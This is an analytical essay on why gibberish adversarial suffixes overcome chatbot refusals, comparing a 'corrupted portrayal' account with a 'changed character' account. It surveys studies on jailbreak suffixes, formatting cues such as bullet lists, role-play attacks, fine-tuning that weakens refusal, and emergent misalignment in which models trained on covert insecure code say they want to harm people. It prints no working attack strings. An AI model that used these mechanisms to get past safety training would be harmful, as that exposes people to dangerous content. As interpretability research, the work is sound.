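The word "Okay" made the model more or less safe depending on the punctuation and spacing before it. After a blank line, it tended to start a passage of reasoning, which often described the request as dangerous. After a space, it tended to lead straight into an answer. Refusal was therefore sensitive to trivial changes before any tuning, at least in this model. In two Qwen 3 base models, however, "Okay" after a blank line reduced refusals.

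Developers can also build safety into a base model. When Li and colleagues tested their self-checking models before any tuning, attacks succeeded at most 2.9% of the time on one benchmark, compared with 9.9% for an ordinary base model.

This makes it harder to divide a suffix's effect between the predictor and refusal training. Suppose a base model refuses half of all harmful requests, and a suffix reduces that to one in a hundred. The odds of complying rise from 1:1 to 99:1, and the decomposition attributes the whole increase to the predictor, even though the suffix may only have removed a refusal.

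Whether this counts against the argument that imitators stay human-like depends on whom the model was imitating. If it learned to refuse from people who turn down dangerous requests, a suffix that removes the refusal makes it a worse imitator of those people, since gibberish would not change their minds. The predictor reading would then be right even though refusal failed. If the model learned to refuse from chatbot transcripts, the suffix shows only that it copied the chatbot imperfectly. Most recent base models have probably learned from both.

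### Do suffixes carry meaning?

The internal measurements also don't explain why gibberish moves the activations in a direction that helps the attack. The tokens may draw on real patterns that the model learned from text. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Unleashing the Unseen*, tested this idea by searching for suffixes without using any harmful text. They collected harmless questions and had a language model write the answers in one of two styles, as verse or point by point. They then searched for a single suffix that would make a chatbot use that style for any question, and added it to 520 harmful requests.

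| Style used in the search | Model | Harmless answers in that style | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verse | Llama-2-7B-Chat | 88% | 0% |
| Point by point | Llama-2-7B-Chat | 87% | 68% |
| Verse | Mistral-7B | 77% | 67% |
| Point by point | Mistral-7B | 88% | 88% |

Both suffixes controlled Llama 2's style on harmless questions equally well, but only the point-by-point suffix overcame its refusals, so the style it evoked made the difference. Similarly, a stray space led some chatbots to begin a numbered list, an opening that people rarely follow with a refusal.

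Fine-tuning without any suffix gave a similar result. After training on 1,000 harmless point-by-point answers, GPT-4o answered 72.7% of harmful requests. The figure was 4.9% after training on verse and 0.5% after training on ordinary harmless answers. The point-by-point format seems to weaken refusal whether a suffix or fine-tuning leads the model to use it.

Zhao and colleagues also used harmful examples to find suffixes, then added those suffixes to harmless questions. One suffix that overcame 77.8% of Llama 2's refusals also made the model answer 79% of the harmless questions in bullet points. Some attack suffixes therefore work partly by prompting an ordinary style of writing. But other suffixes produced no style that the researchers could identify, and the researchers acknowledge that these may have no meaningful feature, or one that people don't recognise.

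Wang and colleagues show how training can give an arbitrary word such an effect. Most of the worked reasoning examples in one stage of Olmo 3's training begin with "Okay". The researchers replaced that word throughout the data with "chicken", a word unrelated to mathematics, and retrained the model from an earlier checkpoint. When they started its answers with "Chicken", it solved 37.2% of a set of mathematics problems, compared with 2.4% for a model trained on the unedited data.

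Such associations are not errors by the standard of next-token prediction, and some suffixes may exploit similar, unnoticed associations with compliance. But unlike "chicken", which appeared in the relevant position many times, a whole optimised suffix almost certainly never appeared there, so any learned association must involve parts of the string.

The other possibility is that the tokens affect refusal by accident, with nothing in human writing connecting them to compliance. A model may represent more concepts than it has independent directions to store them in. Some unrelated concepts would then overlap slightly, and activating one would weakly activate or suppress another. In an invented example, a search finds 20 tokens that, because of such overlaps, each push the activations against the refusal direction by 0.1. Each token has little effect alone, but together their pushes add up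 to 2.

Attack suffixes transfer unreliably between models, and most gibberish prompts that elicit an exact sentence fail when one token is replaced. Both findings fit accidental overlap better than reliance on patterns in text, because a suffix that relied on such patterns should often work on other models trained on similar data and usually survive small edits. But accidental overlap doesn't explain why some attack suffixes make a model answer harmless questions in a recognisable style.

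It is quite possible that the gibberish suffix makes the model start a bulleted list by accident, and that everything after that follows patterns in human text. A person who saw the suffix would have no reason to start a list. But bulleted lists are a normal kind of human writing, and it is not strange for a model to continue one with instructions.

Researchers could test whether suffixes exploit learned associations or accidental overlaps by training two base models on the same data from different random starting weights, then checking whether suffixes found on one also work on the other. The two models should share most learned associations but few accidental overlaps. Because neither model would have had refusal training, researchers could also learn something about the pretrained predictor that they can't learn from measurements on chatbots.

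## Whether the model plays the assistant badly or plays someone else

The network that writes a chatbot's replies can also continue a novel or a forum argument, so some researchers think of the chatbot as one of many characters the network can write. On this view, a gibberish suffix might work by making the network write its usual character badly, or by making it write a different character who is willing to help with the harmful request.

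### One character among many

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, name this idea and collect the evidence for it. To predict text well, a model has to learn how all sorts of speakers talk, including real people, fictional characters and AIs. Tuning then selects one of these characters, the Assistant, and refines it. Each training example is evidence about the Assistant, so tuning favours characters who would have given the answer in that example. To predict what a chatbot will do, we should ask what the Assistant would do.

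Models trained to write insecure code when nobody asked for it sometimes start producing statements that they want to harm people. The effect disappears if the training prompts explicitly ask for insecure code. This makes sense if the model infers what kind of person would write each answer, because writing insecure code suggests malice when it is done secretly but not when it is requested.

Chatbots also sometimes describe themselves as people. A Claude model running a vending business told a customer that it was wearing a navy blue blazer. Researchers found a feature inside GPT-4o that strongly controls this kind of broad misbehaviour and also responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text. *Story Imprinting* (2026) reported that when models were trained on stories about human characters, with no direct evidence about the Assistant, the Assistant still picked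 up traits from the characters it resembled.

One reader objected that the theory could have explained the opposite results equally well. If training on insecure code had not made models malicious, the theory's supporters could have said that most insecure code comes from careless but well-meaning programmers. A co-author replied that the training examples look deliberate rather than careless. The reader accepted that some other results are harder to explain away, but still wanted predictions made in advance. *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety*, a forum essay, calls the theory an incomplete model of how AI behaves.

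Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete this account is. They cite work in which a small share of internal features, under 1% in one study, appeared only in tuned models. Those features often relate to refusal, so refusal may depend less on characters learned in pretraining than the Assistant's other traits do. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) adds that tuned models, unlike base models, can recognise when they are generating text themselves. The Assistant therefore differs somewhat from the other characters a model can play.

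### A drunk author

Gibberish attacks are hard to explain with this theory. Marks and colleagues doubt that the model predicts the Assistant is more likely to help someone whose request ends in an odd string. They propose that the string exploits a bug in the underlying model and so corrupts its portrayal of the Assistant, much as getting a novelist drunk would change how a character behaves. Once the answer begins compliantly, the model assigns a high probability to the Assistant complying and continues the answer accordingly.

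This explanation has two steps, and only the first involves a fault. Suppose, using invented numbers, that before any suffix is added, the model assigns a 1 in 1,000 chance to writing a character who would comply. A complying character opens with "Sure, here's how" half the time, and a refusing character does so once in a million times. The opening should then appear in about 1 in 2,000 replies. If a suffix raises that to 45% without making a complying character more likely, the opening appears about 900 times as often as it should.

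The second step is valid reasoning from a false premise. The opening is 500,000 times as likely to come from a complying character, so after reading it the model should put the odds of compliance at about 500 to 1, as a human reader would.

The second step is well supported. Lyu and colleagues found that base models readily continue either a refusal or a harmful answer once it has begun. *ShallowDefend* reports a related result for a model that writes down a decision before its reply. Overwriting the decision made the reply safer or less safe to match. Geiping and colleagues found an exception when they forced Llama 2 to begin with an obscene opening. The model then apologised and refused, as a polite character might after blurting out something rude.

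The first step is harder to test, because almost any strange behaviour could be explained as a bug. Marks and colleagues compare such errors to a character in a story who gives the wrong boiling point of water. The author may have intended the mistake or may not have known better, and could still be trying to write the character either way. It would be different if the author were using the numbers to send a coded message. Gibberish attacks resemble a mistake made from ignorance only if the model is still trying to portray the Assistant, and its output alone does not show that.

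The comparison with drunkenness also understates the fault, because a suffix search looks for the particular mistake the attacker wants, whereas a drunk author's mistakes are unplanned.

### A cue that changes the character

A reader of the post suggested that the string instead persuades the author to change the character. To the model, the gibberish might mean something like "the Assistant should give in to its desire to please". Marks, Lindsey and Olah do not seem to have replied. Another suggestion in the discussion was that the model's internal concepts overlap by accident, which could produce such a change even if the string means nothing.

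With the same invented numbers, a change of character would have to be large. For the compliant opening to appear 45% of the time, the odds that the model is writing a complying character must rise from 1:999 to 9:1. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{P(\text{complying} \mid \text{string})}{P(\text{refusing} \mid \text{string})} = \frac{P(\text{string} \mid \text{complying})}{P(\text{string} \mid \text{refusing})} \times \frac{1}{999}$$

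so the string would need to be about 9,000 times as common in conversations with complying characters as in conversations with refusing ones. That sounds absurd for a string nobody has ever written. But if the model treated 20 tokens as separate clues, each would need to be only about 1.6 times as common. A search could plausibly find 20 such tokens.

Gibberish can act as a meaningful cue. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026), a thesis, describes a search for unreadable suffixes that reproduce a concept's effect inside a model. A suffix found for the German language worked on new prompts and transferred well to other models. The match was weaker for refusal, so the German result may not carry over to attacks.

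Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence in *From Stories to Features*. They had language models write roughly two million short stories in pairs, one showing a concept such as honesty and the other its opposite. They used these pairs to calculate a direction for each of 1,036 concepts, in the same way as the refusal direction. They then measured how attack suffixes moved three tuned models along these directions, just before the models began to answer.

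The suffixes moved all three models toward concepts such as generating harmful content and disclosing secrets. In Qwen3-8B, one of the three largest shifts was toward fulfilling a request written in cipher. A person might read a request followed by strange symbols in roughly the same way, so this shift fits the idea that the suffix changes how the model interprets the situation.

Pushing the activations back the other way cut the average harmfulness score from 0.527 to 0.079 in Qwen3-8B, while pushing them in random directions cut it only to 0.377. In a Llama 3.1 model, the score fell from 0.340 to 0.201, and random pushes hardly changed it. These directions matter to the attack. But when a model is about to write something harmful, its activations should look more like those for a story about harmful content, whatever the cause. Scherbakov and colleagues also warn that a strong reading may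 come from a related concept instead.

The model might also stop writing a character altogether. When a user sent Claude Opus 4.5 only the word "prompt" in curly brackets, it replied with a long stretch of code, apparently because it processed the conversation as part of a program. Many of the strings that Geiping and colleagues found also look like code. Marks and colleagues treat the Claude case as a break in character, but they do not apply this explanation to gibberish attacks.

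### How firmly training holds the character

The character account is more plausible if a model can easily be moved out of the Assistant character. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Assistant Axis* on three open chat models with 27 to 70 billion parameters. They had each model play 275 roles, such as a consultant, a jester and a ghost, and answer the same 240 questions in each role. They subtracted the average activations across the roles from the average for the model's default behaviour to get a direction, the Assistant Axis, which measures how closely a model is acting like its usual self.

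Pushing the chat models away from the Assistant end of the axis made them more likely to take on new identities, and some invented birthplaces and careers. Much of the axis seems to come from pretraining. Two base models pushed toward the Assistant end more often described themselves as something like a therapist or consultant.

The models also moved away from the Assistant end without any attack, especially in conversations with emotionally vulnerable users or about the nature of AI. Deliberate attacks had a much larger effect. The researchers tested 1,100 pairings of a harmful question with an instruction to play a character likely to answer it. The models gave harmful responses 65.3% to 88.5% of the time, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the questions alone. Keeping the activations from moving too far from the Assistant end reduced harmful responses by nearly 60% (roughly 50% in Anthropic's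 summary) without hurting performance on tests of ability. Lu and colleagues conclude that training "only loosely tethers" models to the Assistant.

All of these attacks were role-play in plain English. A person asked to play an extremist might also write what an extremist would say, so the results show that a model changes character easily when asked, but not that a meaningless string can have the same effect.

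Role-play may work differently from a suffix. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) concludes that the main problem in role-play attacks is an injected persona rather than weak refusal. In one test, strengthening refusal still left these attacks succeeding 38% of the time, and suppressing the adopted persona as well reduced that to 17.5%. For suffixes, by contrast, Ball and colleagues found that the push against refusal was the strongest predictor of success.

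The Assistant Axis could help answer this question. If a suffix changes the character the model plays, the model should move away from the Assistant end before it writes anything, and holding it near that end should stop many attacks. If the suffix only makes the reply start with compliant words, the model should stay near the Assistant end until those words appear.

### What each account predicts

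The two accounts also lead to different predictions about how a base model would respond to the same request and string, and about the rest of a chatbot's answer.

| | Bug in the portrayal | Change of character |
|---|---|---|
| Base model with the same string | The target words become likely, but other compliant openings need not | Many compliant openings become more likely, because the speaker has changed |
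| Rest of the answer | Much the same as if someone had supplied the opening by hand | The string keeps mattering, and the new character may show in tone or other opinions |
| Harmless question with the same string | The usual Assistant, perhaps after an odd opening | The new character answers this too |

The base-model predictions depend on the bug or the cue coming from pretraining. If tuning created it, the base model might not respond to the string, and the attack would be a failure of tuning.

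No published experiment seems to have made the base-model comparison for this purpose, and the other evidence is mixed. Cherepanova and Zou made chatbots recite a chosen sentence about a moth, which is hard to explain as a change of character. But Ben-Tov and colleagues found that many suffixes still made harmful answers more likely when the compliant opening was already in place. The simplest version of the bug account does not predict that, although a bug could keep affecting the answer while the string stays in the context. Zhao and colleagues describe a suffix that also turned harmless answers into bullet points. This fits a cue better than a bug, although the suffix cued a format rather than a personality.

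### Whether the author and the character come apart

Both accounts assume that we can separate the underlying model from the character it writes, but Marks and colleagues report a result that makes it harder to do so. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished user message in which a coin flip would decide between a harmless task and a harmful one. The user was speaking, so the Assistant's preferences should not have affected how the model predicted the flip. Yet in one example, the model predicted the result that led to the harmless task 88% of the time and the other result 1% of the time. Its base model treated such coins as roughly fair.

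Nguyen (2026), in *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn*, found the same bias in most of the tuned open models tested, while the base models were close to even. Counting only the two possible results, the tuned Qwen 2.5 model with 14 billion parameters gave the harmless one a probability of about 83%, and a tuned Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion gave it about 54%. The Assistant's preferences may carry over to the other speakers the model writes, or tuning may have changed the predictor itself. Nguyen's results do not distinguish between these possibilities. If the predictor itself has changed, a suffix may act on both the author and the character.

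### What follows for imitation

On the bug account, suffix attacks are failures of the predictor even when the output looks human. A person might write a hotwiring tutorial, but the model's representation of the character gave it no reason to begin one there. The human-like continuation hides that error. The account also allows such errors to produce openings that aren't compliant. Marks and colleagues expect dangerous AI behaviour to come from familiar traits such as ambition or resentment, but an opening forced by a bug does not come from any trait.

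On the character account, the attacks are mostly not evidence of bad prediction, because the model is still imitating someone and the attacker has only changed whom. This holds if the suffix's tokens really are more common around people who comply. But if the model has added up 20 weak associations that no human text supports in combination, it is imitating a human character for a reason no human author would have, which is also a prediction error.
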